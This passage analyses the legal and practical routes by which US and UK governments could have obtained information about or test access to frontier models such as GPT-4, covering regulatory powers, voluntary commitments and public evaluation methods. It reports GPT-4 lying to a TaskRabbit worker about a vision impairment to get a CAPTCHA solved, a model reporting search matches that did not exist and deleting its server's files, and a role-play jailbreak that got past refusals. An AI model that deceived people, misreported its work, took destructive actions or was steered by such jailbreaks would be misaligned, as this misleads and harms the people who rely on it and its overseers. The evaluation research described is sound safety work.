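One of the FTC's two ways to compel answers was section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to file a special report for a study of their industry, even if it doesn't suspect them of anything. In February 2020 it had sent such orders to Microsoft, Facebook and Google's parent company about their past acquisitions. It first publicly used section 6(b) on the business of frontier AI in January 2024, when its *Order to File a Special Report* gave companies 45 days to describe investments and partnerships involving generative AI developers. In a later order, the FTC asked chatbot companies how they monitored for harm before and after releasing a product.

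A civil investigative demand is similar to a subpoena. The FTC uses it when it is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices and has reason to believe that someone holds relevant material. The recipient can ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to persuade a federal court to enforce the demand, and courts usually do so if the questions are relevant and not too burdensome.

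The law's definition of documents includes data stored electronically, so an FTC lawyer might have argued that a demand for documents could cover a model's weights. The FTC is not known to have tried this with a frontier model. Some companies agreed in FTC settlements to delete models they had built with illegally collected data, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Many of the FTC's data security settlements also required outside audits. The FTC could therefore have obtained regular tests of a model through a settlement, but only after an investigation that might have taken years.

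### The FTC's demand to OpenAI

The FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand in July 2023. The demand was 20 pages long, according to Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023), and contained 49 inquiries and requests for 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). FTC investigations are normally secret, but the Washington Post published a redacted copy of the demand on July 13.

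The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had mishandled personal data or had harmed people in other ways, such as by damaging their reputations. Its questions covered:

- where OpenAI got its training data, how it vetted the data and how it kept personal information out;
- how it assessed risk and safety before releasing a model;
- what it did about false or damaging statements that its models made about real people;
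- a fault in March 2023 that showed some users the titles of other people's chats and some payment information;
- prompt injection attacks, in which someone writes text that gets a model to ignore its instructions;
- what OpenAI had told customers about its products' accuracy and limitations.

The FTC also asked for complaints about the harms that OpenAI had listed as "safety challenges" in the GPT-4 System Card. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* notes that these included cyberattacks and the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons. Complaints were unlikely to reveal dangerous capabilities, since someone who had used GPT-4 to plan an attack would have had little reason to complain to OpenAI.

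The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought the FTC wanted both to learn about a new technology and to find evidence that OpenAI had misled or harmed consumers. The FTC's demand suited both aims. It would also have given officials their first legally compelled account of how OpenAI checked its models before release, but the demand came almost four months after GPT-4 launched.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the FTC was exceeding its powers. In a letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023), he asked what evidence the FTC had before it issued the demand. He compared its approach to regulating cell phone design to enforce the do-not-call list, and argued that questions about bias and misinformation threatened free speech. The free speech objection deserves more attention than the complaint about evidence. OpenAI had disclosed the March data fault, which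 was reason enough to ask about privacy, but the connection between false statements about public affairs and consumer protection is less clear.

### Why answers are not a test

If the FTC had asked how OpenAI checked whether GPT-4 could help someone make a nerve agent, and OpenAI had answered fully and honestly, the FTC would have learned which experts OpenAI hired, what they asked and how they judged the replies. It would not have learned what the model could do with a better prompt or after fine-tuning on chemistry papers, because nobody had tried either.

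The FTC would have learned more by demanding the underlying records than by asking about policy. It could have asked for the transcripts and for figures missing from the System Card, such as the number of questions about weapons. If OpenAI's experts had asked 200 questions about nerve agents and judged 10 of the answers useful, a government chemist could have read all 200 answers and disagreed with those judgments. But the chemist could not have asked the model a follow-up question, or found out whether some of the other 190 answers failed only because the expert had worded the question badly.

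The chemist would have needed access to the model to do that. The FTC could have bought the same query access as anyone else, but in its published demand it did not request an early version of the model or one without safety training. No one had clearly established that the FTC could require a company to run a new experiment and report the result.

One advantage of compelled answers over voluntary ones is that lying in them can be a crime. They can also show officials what to investigate. If OpenAI had admitted that it never tested a particular ability, a government team with access to the model would have known to test that ability first.

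### Export controls, emergency powers and federal money

The US government could also have offered permission or money in exchange for information.

The Commerce Department runs the main export controls on goods, software and data with both civilian and military uses. A company needs a license to export an item on the department's control list to certain countries, and "exporting" can include showing the item to a foreigner inside the US. The department can impose license requirements immediately, as it did on August 26, 2022, in a letter to Nvidia covering sales of certain advanced chips to China and Russia. In theory, it could have listed the weights of powerful models in the same way, then asked for test results before granting a license.

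The controls generally don't apply to software that anyone can download, so they would have given the department little power over a model like BLOOM. A company might also have argued that the rules restricted free speech. Courts accepted that argument in the 1990s when they struck down export rules against publishing encryption software, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks it is weaker for weights, because people can't read them. In any case, a developer that kept its weights in the US and exported nothing on the list would not have needed to apply.

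The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions with a foreign element after declaring an emergency that comes at least partly from abroad. Presidents have used it mainly for sanctions. OpenAI sold subscriptions abroad, so the President could have tried to make those sales conditional on a safety evaluation. But the Act exempts personal communications and "informational materials," and a chatbot's answers might well count as either.

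Attaching conditions to federal money was the least confrontational way to obtain information or access. The President can set conditions on government contracts if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing, and courts apply that standard leniently. A contract clause could have required a developer to have outside experts examine a model before releasing it. Conditions on grants are harder for the President to set, because that power comes mainly from Congress.

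A company could have avoided such a clause by refusing the contract, and OpenAI did not depend on federal money. But Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers and much of its funding, had large federal contracts. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could forbid contractors from dealing with developers that ignored its conditions. The institute calls this approach novel and aggressive but expects that courts would uphold it. Such a rule would have given the government real influence over OpenAI if it had been applied to Microsoft in early 2023.

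### UK competition and data protection law

The CMA's powers depended on the kind of inquiry it opened. Under the Competition Act 1998, if it had reasonable grounds to suspect an illegal agreement or abuse of market power, it could demand documents and information, question people and, with a warrant, search premises. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, it could compel answers when it reviewed a merger or ran a formal market study. The maximum fine for ignoring a request was £30,000, or £15,000 a day, which a company the size of Google could easily afford.

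The CMA's review of foundation models in May 2023 was an initial review rather than a formal market study, so the "short information requests" it sent to developers were voluntary. It could have opened a market study and compelled answers about competition or consumer harm, but it could not easily have demanded a test. Parliament addressed that gap in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the CMA require certain very large technology companies to perform a specified demonstration or test. This power is meant for regulating competition in digital markets, but it shows how a legislature can give a regulator the legal right to require a test.

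The Information Commissioner's Office had stronger powers than the CMA in some respects. It could send a company an information notice, which required written answers, or an assessment notice, which required the company to let officials onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, make staff available for interview and allow officials to watch it process personal data. A company that ignored either notice risked a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The company could appeal against a notice to a tribunal, and normally did not have to comply until the tribunal had ruled.

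The assessment notice was the UK power that came closest to giving officials access to a running model. A language model processes personal data when it answers a question about a real person, so officials could have asked to watch it do so. But they would have needed a data protection reason for each request. They could easily have justified testing whether GPT-4 would reveal someone's home address, but it would have been harder to justify testing whether it could write malicious software. The Information Commissioner is not publicly known to have sent either kind of notice to a frontier developer about its models before November 2023. In October 2023 the Commissioner's office did issue a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology, because it thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, especially children's.

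### The National Security and Investment Act

The UK law with the most relevant purpose was the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took full effect in January 2022. It lets a minister review an acquisition that might threaten national security and block it or attach conditions. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain deals in advance. During a review, the minister can require information and call witnesses.

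The Act covers intellectual property as well as companies. The government first used it to block a deal in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. If a foreign buyer had tried to acquire a British developer of large language models, the minister could probably have made the sale conditional on letting officials examine the models.

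However, the power depends on a transaction. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, before the Act applied, and OpenAI could release GPT-4 without selling anything to a new owner. Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. The Act can cover foreign companies that supply customers in the UK, so a minister might have been able to call in that deal. But a review would have judged whether Microsoft's investment created a risk, and OpenAI's model would have been just as capable without it. The government published no order under the Act about a frontier developer before November 2023.

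### Reaching a company in San Francisco

One leading developer, Google DeepMind, was in London, where UK authorities could easily reach it. OpenAI did not announce a UK office, its first outside the US, until June 28, 2023. A UK regulator could send a demand to a company in California, but a British court would not necessarily enforce it.

In the spring of 2023, UK law was unusually unfavorable to authorities seeking documents from foreign companies. That February, the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled that the CMA could not use the Competition Act to demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen, even though both groups had UK subsidiaries. The Supreme Court had placed a similar limit on the Serious Fraud Office in 2021, in a case about an American engineering company. The Court of Appeal later overturned the BMW and Volkswagen ruling, but as the law stood for most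 of 2023, OpenAI could probably have ignored a CMA demand under that Act.

Data protection law was better suited to regulating foreign companies because it expressly covers those that offer services to people in the UK, but enforcing it was slow. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023 on the ground that Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, and a higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025.

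At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, using a European law that the UK had largely copied into its own. OpenAI had no office in Italy, but it blocked ChatGPT there, gave users more information and more control over their data, and restored the service on April 28. The threat of losing a national market brought changes within a month, while a demand for documents might have taken years to enforce. The UK could have made a similar threat, but officials would have had to weigh it against the government's hope of attracting AI companies to London.

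The Italian authority got OpenAI to change its privacy notices and settings and to give users a way to object to its use of their data. The authority did not get to test GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities, and it had no obvious legal basis for asking to do so.

### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government published its white paper on AI regulation on March 29, 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's release. It proposed no new power to demand information or access. It set out five principles for regulators to apply under existing law: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions.

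The white paper proposed no new AI statute at first. The government argued that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and soon go out of date. It expected to ask Parliament later to require regulators to have due regard to the principles, if experience showed this was necessary. That duty would have applied to regulators, and developers would still have had no obligation to give anyone access to their models.

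Leaving AI to existing regulators was a defensible approach for UK banks and hospitals, which those regulators already understood. But no regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model that could give legal advice, write software and discuss chemistry. By June 2023 the Foundation Model Taskforce was relying on companies' promises of access, and it had no legal power to compel access if a company changed its mind.

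### Executive Order 14110

The US acted on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models," meaning powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The companies had to report on:

- how they were training such models and protecting the training from interference;
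- who owned and held the weights, and how they were protecting them;
- the results of red-teaming tests.

The order did not name section 705, but the Institute for Law & AI concludes from the order's wording and later Commerce Department statements that the section was its main legal basis. Companies had to send the department reports but did not have to hand over a model. For example, a company that had tested whether its model could write malicious software had to disclose the results, but officials had no right under this section to repeat the test with different prompts.

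The order's initial thresholds would not have covered GPT-4 either. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Even a cluster of 25,000 A100s would reach only about 8 × 10¹⁸, a twelfth of that. The government was preparing for the next generation of models, which was sensible by October, but it would have learned nothing about GPT-4 from an identical order a year earlier.

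The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports by January 29, 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never put it into effect. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### Whether the Act allowed it

Republican politicians, libertarian writers and some industry groups doubted that Biden could use the Defense Production Act this way. Some argued that the Act was for increasing production, not restricting it, and others that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI finds both arguments weak. Section 705 concerns information, and Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defense. In 2003 Congress also amended section 705 to expressly allow studies of the country's industrial capabilities. Asking the developers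 of the most powerful models how those models work and are protected looks much like such a study.

Critics have a better argument from the history of section 705. The Commerce Department's surveys had described an industry at one moment, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected to using the section even for ordinary peacetime surveys, which he thought intruded on business owners. His objection has no legal force, but it suggests that presidents had not always read the power broadly.

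No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order. The government probably had the better case for a one-time demand for existing test results. Its case would have been weaker for a permanent reporting system, and weaker still if it had ordered companies to hand over models.

### The renewed dispute in 2026

That last possibility became a practical question in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration considered a system that would give the government access to such models before the public. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the President had no clear authority to make this system mandatory. They read section 705 as a minor power for finding weak points in defense supply chains, and saw no direct link between vetting a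 commercial model and a particular defense effort. They thought relying on the emergency powers laws would require an even broader reading of the law.

Ball and Frazier also wrote that Biden had used the Act to require model testing, but the order demanded only test results. The difference matters to their argument because a court could agree with them about compulsory vetting and still uphold a duty to report.

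The administration had already threatened to use the Act more aggressively than Biden did. In February 2026 the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or lose its contract, and officials raised the possibility of invoking the Act. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). After Anthropic refused, the government designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*.

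On June 2, the President signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to voluntarily let agencies test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

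Critics doubt that companies are free to refuse. The administration finalized its testing framework in August without publishing it, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that the administration imposed export controls on a leading developer earlier in the year, and that a senior official said it would probably do the same to a company that did not cooperate. Cato, a libertarian think tank, generally opposes such powers, but its example shows how a government can use one law to get access that another law doesn't clearly provide.

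Export controls were also available in March 2023, but a government that had used them to get access to GPT-4 would still have needed to know what to test.

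## Access through public interfaces, contracts and voluntary offers

Officials needed no legal power to use GPT-4, because from its release on March 14, 2023, anyone in the US or UK could pay $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus and question the model through a web page. Other routes depended on an application, a contract or a download. None of them is publicly known to have given either government access to a frontier model before its release.

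| Route | Main model | Tests it allowed | Tests without safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | GPT-4 | Conversations typed by hand | No |
| OpenAI's API | GPT-4, after a wait | Automated question sets | Only on older models |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Codex | Automated programming tasks | Yes, on Codex |
| Microsoft's cloud for US agencies, from June | GPT-4 | Automated question sets, unclassified only | No |
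| Downloaded weights | BLOOM or LLaMA | Any test, including fine-tuning | Yes |

### An ordinary account

A subscriber to ChatGPT Plus had to type each question by hand, because OpenAI banned automated data collection except through its API. OpenAI also soon limited subscribers to 25 GPT-4 messages every three hours. At that rate, the 30,000 attempts needed to catch an answer that GPT-4 gave once in 10,000 attempts would have taken 150 days of typing around the clock with one account.

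The API removed that problem but had a waitlist. OpenAI gave priority to people who contributed a test to OpenAI Evals, so a government team with one good benchmark might have moved up the queue. People were still waiting on June 13, according to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Customers could not fine-tune GPT-4, only older models from the GPT-3 family, some of which had no safety training.

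A dangerous-capability evaluation would also have put the account at risk. OpenAI's usage policies banned requests for help with weapons or malicious software. Its *Terms of Use* (2023) allowed the company to suspend a customer whose use posed a security risk, and to close any account with 30 days' notice. The terms made no exception for government testers. An official could have asked for permission, and OpenAI might well have agreed, since it had recruited outside experts to ask the same kinds of questions. But the company would then have known about the test and could have set conditions.

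Customers also had to cover OpenAI's losses from any claims that arose from their use of the service. US agencies generally can't make such an open-ended promise, because it could commit money that Congress has not approved. The terms' only clause on federal agencies described the service as commercial software and did not remove this requirement. Government lawyers know how to negotiate changes to such terms, but a tester who wanted to start in March would have had to wait for them to do so.

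The terms were better on the secrecy of test questions. OpenAI promised not to use material from the API to improve its services, but it could use ChatGPT conversations for this unless the user opted out. It could still use questions from either one to enforce its policies.

### Refusals and changing versions

The models available to the public had safety training, which could hide much of what they were able to answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 a set of 100 questions that the model was not supposed to answer, and read every reply. The March version answered 21 directly and the June version five. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak that told the model to play an amoral chatbot, the March version answered 78 and the June version 31.

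In March, a tester who only asked the questions directly would have missed 57 answers that the jailbreak produced. Jailbreaks therefore partly substituted for a version without safety training. They became less useful as OpenAI improved its defenses, and even in March the jailbreak left 22 questions unanswered. The researchers also counted answers regardless of whether they were correct.

Scores could fall for reasons unrelated to ability. In March, 52 percent of GPT-4's solutions to easy programming problems passed when the researchers submitted them unedited. In June only 10 percent did, mainly because the new version put formatting marks around its programs. When the researchers removed the marks, 70 percent passed. The June version also tended to ignore an instruction to reason step by step, which had brought out the model's best performance in March, and its accuracy at recognizing prime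 numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent on questions where guessing would have scored 50.

API customers could protect themselves against such changes. OpenAI announced on June 13 that the general name "gpt-4" would switch to the new version two weeks later, but customers could keep using the March version by requesting it by its full name. OpenAI planned to withdraw that version in September but, after complaints, kept it available until at least June 2024. Customers had to trust the company's assurance that a fixed version stayed the same.

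Users of the ChatGPT website could not choose a fixed version. *ChatLog* (2023), which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, reports that the chatbot's score on a reading test fell from 58 percent in March to 48 percent in April. The researchers had to infer from the scores that OpenAI had probably updated the model. An official who got a worrying answer one week and a refusal the next would also have had to infer whether the model had changed.

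### Codex and the Researcher Access Program

OpenAI could also withdraw a model. On March 20, it announced that it would end support for Codex, its model for writing software, by March 23. About 100 academic papers had used Codex, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, and other researchers would no longer have been able to check the papers' results.

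After protests, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would keep supporting Codex for researchers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reported. Researchers had to apply through the Researcher Access Program. AI Snake Oil complained that OpenAI did not explain who counted as a researcher, how long approval took or how long access would last. It is unclear whether a civil servant would have qualified.

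The program would have been worth trying. OpenAI had described the latest Codex as a base model, which lacks the later training that makes a model follow instructions and decline requests, and had built some of its GPT-3.5 models on it. A tester could have used Codex to study a fairly recent OpenAI model's knowledge of attacking software without having to get past refusals. But there is no public sign that the program offered GPT-4 as a base model, or any model before its release.

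### Microsoft's service for US agencies

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI's GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* reported on June 8, 2023, twelve weeks after GPT-4's release, that Microsoft was offering the model to US agencies through Azure Government, its cloud service for public bodies. The suggested uses included answering research questions, writing code and summarizing field reports. Vice's *The Defense Department Now Has GPT-4, Thanks to Microsoft* reported that an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which stores military research, had confirmed that it would use the service. This is evidence that a defense body planned to use GPT-4, but not that it planned to evaluate the model.

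An agency's data stayed in the government cloud, and only its queries went over Microsoft's encrypted network to the commercial computers that ran the model. According to Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government*, approved customers could apply to change the content filters and to stop Microsoft from storing their queries and the model's answers. For testers with confidential queries, this was an improvement on an ordinary OpenAI account.

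Microsoft's filters were separate programs that checked the text going into and out of GPT-4. Without them, GPT-4 would still have refused many requests, because OpenAI had trained it to. Microsoft's government service was also unsuitable for secret knowledge about weapons. As late as October, Microsoft (2023) described it as suitable for unclassified work that did not involve controlled information, which is sensitive material that is not classified. The service was open to US federal, state and local bodies and their partners, so a UK department would have had to apply for Microsoft's commercial service.

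### Open and leaked weights

An official who wanted deep access to a language model in spring 2023 could download one, such as BLOOM. In February, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, including those working for governments. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and anyone could then get a copy, though without Meta's permission. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes and fit on two 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs.

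With either model, a government could have run nearly every kind of test that OpenAI could run on GPT-4. Neither model had safety training that would interfere with the tests, and testers could have kept their questions private and the model version fixed. Fine-tuning was also cheap. In March 2023, a Stanford team trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions for less than $600.

But both models were too weak to reveal the limits of GPT-4. On a widely used exam of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Meta reported a score of 63 percent for its largest LLaMA model, and OpenAI reported 86 percent for GPT-4. Tests of the weaker models would have been informative about GPT-4 only if the models succeeded. For example, if LLaMA had written convincing phishing emails, officials could have assumed that GPT-4 could too.

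LLaMA was also worth testing for its own sake, even though it was not a frontier model. Criminals could run the leaked model without filters, and no company could cut off their access, so evidence that it gave useful help with fraud would have mattered to the police. Neither government is publicly known to have run such a test by June.

### The public event at DEF CON

The remaining option was to ask the companies for more access. OpenAI had already arranged for outsiders to test GPT-4 before its release, but they came from a private organization, the Alignment Research Center. Between May and July 2023, the two governments announced three sets of promises from developers.

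The first came on May 4, when the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI would take part in a public evaluation at DEF CON, a hacker conference held each August. Thousands of people would question the companies' models on a platform built by Scale AI to explore how well the models matched the principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework.

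The announcement called these "existing" systems, which ruled out testing before release. It did not name the models, promise more than the chance to question them, or explain what would happen if a company withdrew. The White House presented the event's independence from government as an advantage. Independence made the results more credible, but it meant officials would gain little practice at testing. A conference was also poorly suited to testing whether a model could explain how to make a nerve agent.

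The companies kept this promise, and more than 2,000 people tried the models that August. In the same announcement, the White House said that government cybersecurity experts were helping leading developers protect their models, but it did not announce any access to unreleased models in return.

### "Early or priority access"

On June 12, Rishi Sunak announced a commitment aimed at government testing. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes," which would help to build better evaluations (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*).

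Press reports differed on who had been promised access and to what. The New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023) described early access to new models for "UK researchers," who might have been academics. Hersey's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models* (2023) said the companies would share early versions of new models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) named the government as the recipient but said it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

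An early version of a model might have had few safeguards, like GPT-4-early, while early access to the finished product would have left its refusals in place. "Early or priority access" could also have meant much less. GPT-4's API still had a waitlist that week, so OpenAI could have given the UK "priority access" by moving officials to the front of the queue, which it had already offered to do for anyone who contributed a good test.

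Sunak did not say which models the promise covered, how long before release the companies would share them, or whether testers could fine-tune them. He did not mention a written agreement or any consequence if a company refused. His speech is good evidence that the three companies were willing to be named in public, but it does not indicate that any official had yet used an unreleased model. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

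### The July commitments

The most detailed promises came on July 21, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, accepted the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, with particular attention to:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons;
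- cyberattacks;
- a model's use of tools and its ability to control physical systems;
- a model's ability to copy itself;
- bias and other risks to society.

This described dangerous-capability evaluations much better than anything in the DEF CON announcement. But it applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and it listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the released models. It would not have covered a new model that matched GPT-4 overall but was much better at chemistry.

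The companies promised to draw on "independent domain experts" but did not promise to include anyone from government. The introduction to the commitments referred to testing products before public release, but the testing commitment set no date for the tests and did not specify what access the outside experts would get. Another commitment limited access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it. This was a sensible protection against theft, but it also gave companies a ready reason to refuse officials' requests for access.

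Governments would have learned some results anyway, because the companies agreed to publish reports on their safety evaluations. The companies could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, but security officials would most want to see those findings. The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information about such capabilities with governments, but they set no deadline and did not list what they would share.

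The commitments included no penalty for breaking them. The FTC might have been able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but only if the company had clearly done less than it said. A company could have met the testing commitment by hiring outside experts, without letting any official use the model before release.

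## Test methods available outside the developers

Early access to a model is useful only to someone who knows how to test it. By March 2023, an outsider with an API account could use free software and public test questions to measure a model's knowledge, its reasoning ability and how often it produced toxic text. Outsiders had far fewer ways to test whether a model could do serious harm.

### How a benchmark works

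Each benchmark item has an input and an answer that counts as correct. One anatomy question in MMLU, the 57-subject exam on which GPT-4 scored 86 percent, asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The choices are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis (the correct answer). The tester usually puts a few solved questions before the new one to show the model the format, then asks for the letter of the right choice. A program compares that letter with the answer key, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right.

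A model that only guesses will get about a quarter of four-choice questions right. If it knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 40 percent could therefore come from a model that knows only one answer in five.

The format of the question can also change the score greatly. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested Meta's OPT-175B on HellaSwag, a benchmark that requires a model to pick the most sensible ending for a short passage. The model scored 79.1 percent when they presented each ending separately and 30.2 percent when they listed the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam. An official who used only the exam format would have concluded that the model was barely better than guessing.

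### HELM

The HellaSwag result comes from HELM, a set of benchmarks that Stanford University released in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. Until then, developers had mostly chosen their own tests. The average model had been tested on only 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios, and some well-known models had no test in common. Stanford ran 30 models from 12 organizations under the same conditions and raised the average to 96 percent.

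Ten of the models had public weights, 17 were available with restrictions, usually through an API, and three were closed to the public. One of the closed models belonged to Anthropic, so a university had tested a private Anthropic model before any government is publicly known to have done so.

A scenario in HELM combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as summarizing news articles in English. There were 42 scenarios. For the 16 core ones, the researchers measured up to seven things:

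- accuracy;
- calibration, meaning whether a model that gives its answers a 70 percent probability is right about 70 percent of the time;
- robustness to typing errors and other small changes;
- fairness, for example whether accuracy falls when the text is in another dialect;
- bias;
- toxicity;
- efficiency.

Measuring accuracy alone could miss a model's weaknesses. A large model from Microsoft and Nvidia answered 72.6 percent of questions about stories correctly, the third-best result, but only 38.9 percent after researchers made small changes to the text.

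The HELM evaluation took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, and used about 12.2 billion tokens. API fees came to $38,001, and the open models required about 19,500 GPU-hours, or about 100 days on one eight-GPU server. Each model used about 400 million tokens on average, so running HELM on GPT-4 at its launch price of 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens would have cost roughly $12,000. Either government could easily have afforded that. Skilled labor was the larger cost, since the paper has 50 authors.

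An official would have learned little about dangerous capabilities from HELM. Its scenarios covered disinformation, bias, toxicity and the copying of copyrighted text, but not weapons or cyberattacks. Liang and colleagues found that the largest models wrote realistic headlines supporting a given claim but had mixed success at writing text that urged people to act.

The researchers also gave every model the same simple prompts and acknowledged that more sophisticated prompts would certainly have produced stronger results. Identical prompts make comparisons between models fairer, but an evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities wants to see each model's best performance, even if that takes a different prompt for each one.

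### Other public tests

BIG-bench, released in 2022, contained more than 200 tasks, from logic puzzles to chess, contributed by hundreds of researchers. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, had published the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software that ran many existing benchmarks on a model with standard prompts. OpenAI Evals was similar software for OpenAI's own models and let users add tests. A user could, for example, write 100 questions and answers about network security and get a score the same day.

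A government could have saved weeks of programming by using any of these tools, but it would still have needed questions about weapons and people who knew whether the model's answers would work.

### ARC Evals' test of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals tried to find out whether a model could survive on its own by obtaining money, renting computers and installing copies of itself on them. It was a project of the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that tested GPT-4 before its release. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the project, which later became an independent organization called METR.

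ARC Evals described its staff as a small team of employees and contractors. It did not publish a headcount, but its full report lists 13 authors and nine other people who helped with the tasks or the evaluation process. Either government could have paid for a team of that size.

The team practiced on models that anyone could use. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk from early 2023, Barnes described asking OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to improve the program that controlled it. The model sensibly broke the job into steps and searched a file for the relevant code. The search found nothing, but the model reported matches and summarized them. In other attempts it deleted all the files on its own server. A civil servant with an API account could have run the same test in December 2022.

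OpenAI then gave the team early versions of GPT-4. Barnes explained that June in *Crash Testing GPT-4* that the team had no good way to connect the model to the internet, so a person acted as its web browser and carried out commands such as clicking on a link. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. This is good evidence that the model could invent a useful lie, but weaker evidence that it could have found and hired the worker by itself.

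OpenAI reported that the early versions had failed at autonomous replication. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes OpenAI as writing that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgment.

### Twelve tasks and four agents

The full results came out later in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of four agents. An agent here is a language model plus a program, called scaffolding, that lets it act. The program gives the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes down its reasoning and chooses an action, such as running a command on a computer. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then chooses its next action.

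Two of the agents used the released GPT-4. One had simple scaffolding, and the other could also browse the web and delegate work to copies of itself. The third agent used an early version of GPT-4, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs.

| Task | Agents that completed it | Agents that partly completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a password in a computer's files | 4 | 0 |
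| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 | 0 |
| Find an election figure on Wikipedia | 2 | 0 |
| List the BBC's ten most-read articles | 1 | 2 |
| Install a language model on a rented server | 0 | 1 |
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | 0 | 0 |
| Count the dogs in a picture | 0 | 0 |
| Find a company's new employees and their email addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Write a new language model agent | 0 | 0 |
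| Make the agent's own program restart automatically | 0 | 0 |
| Obtain a student's password with a phishing email | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tune a LLaMA model to handle longer texts | 0 | 0 |

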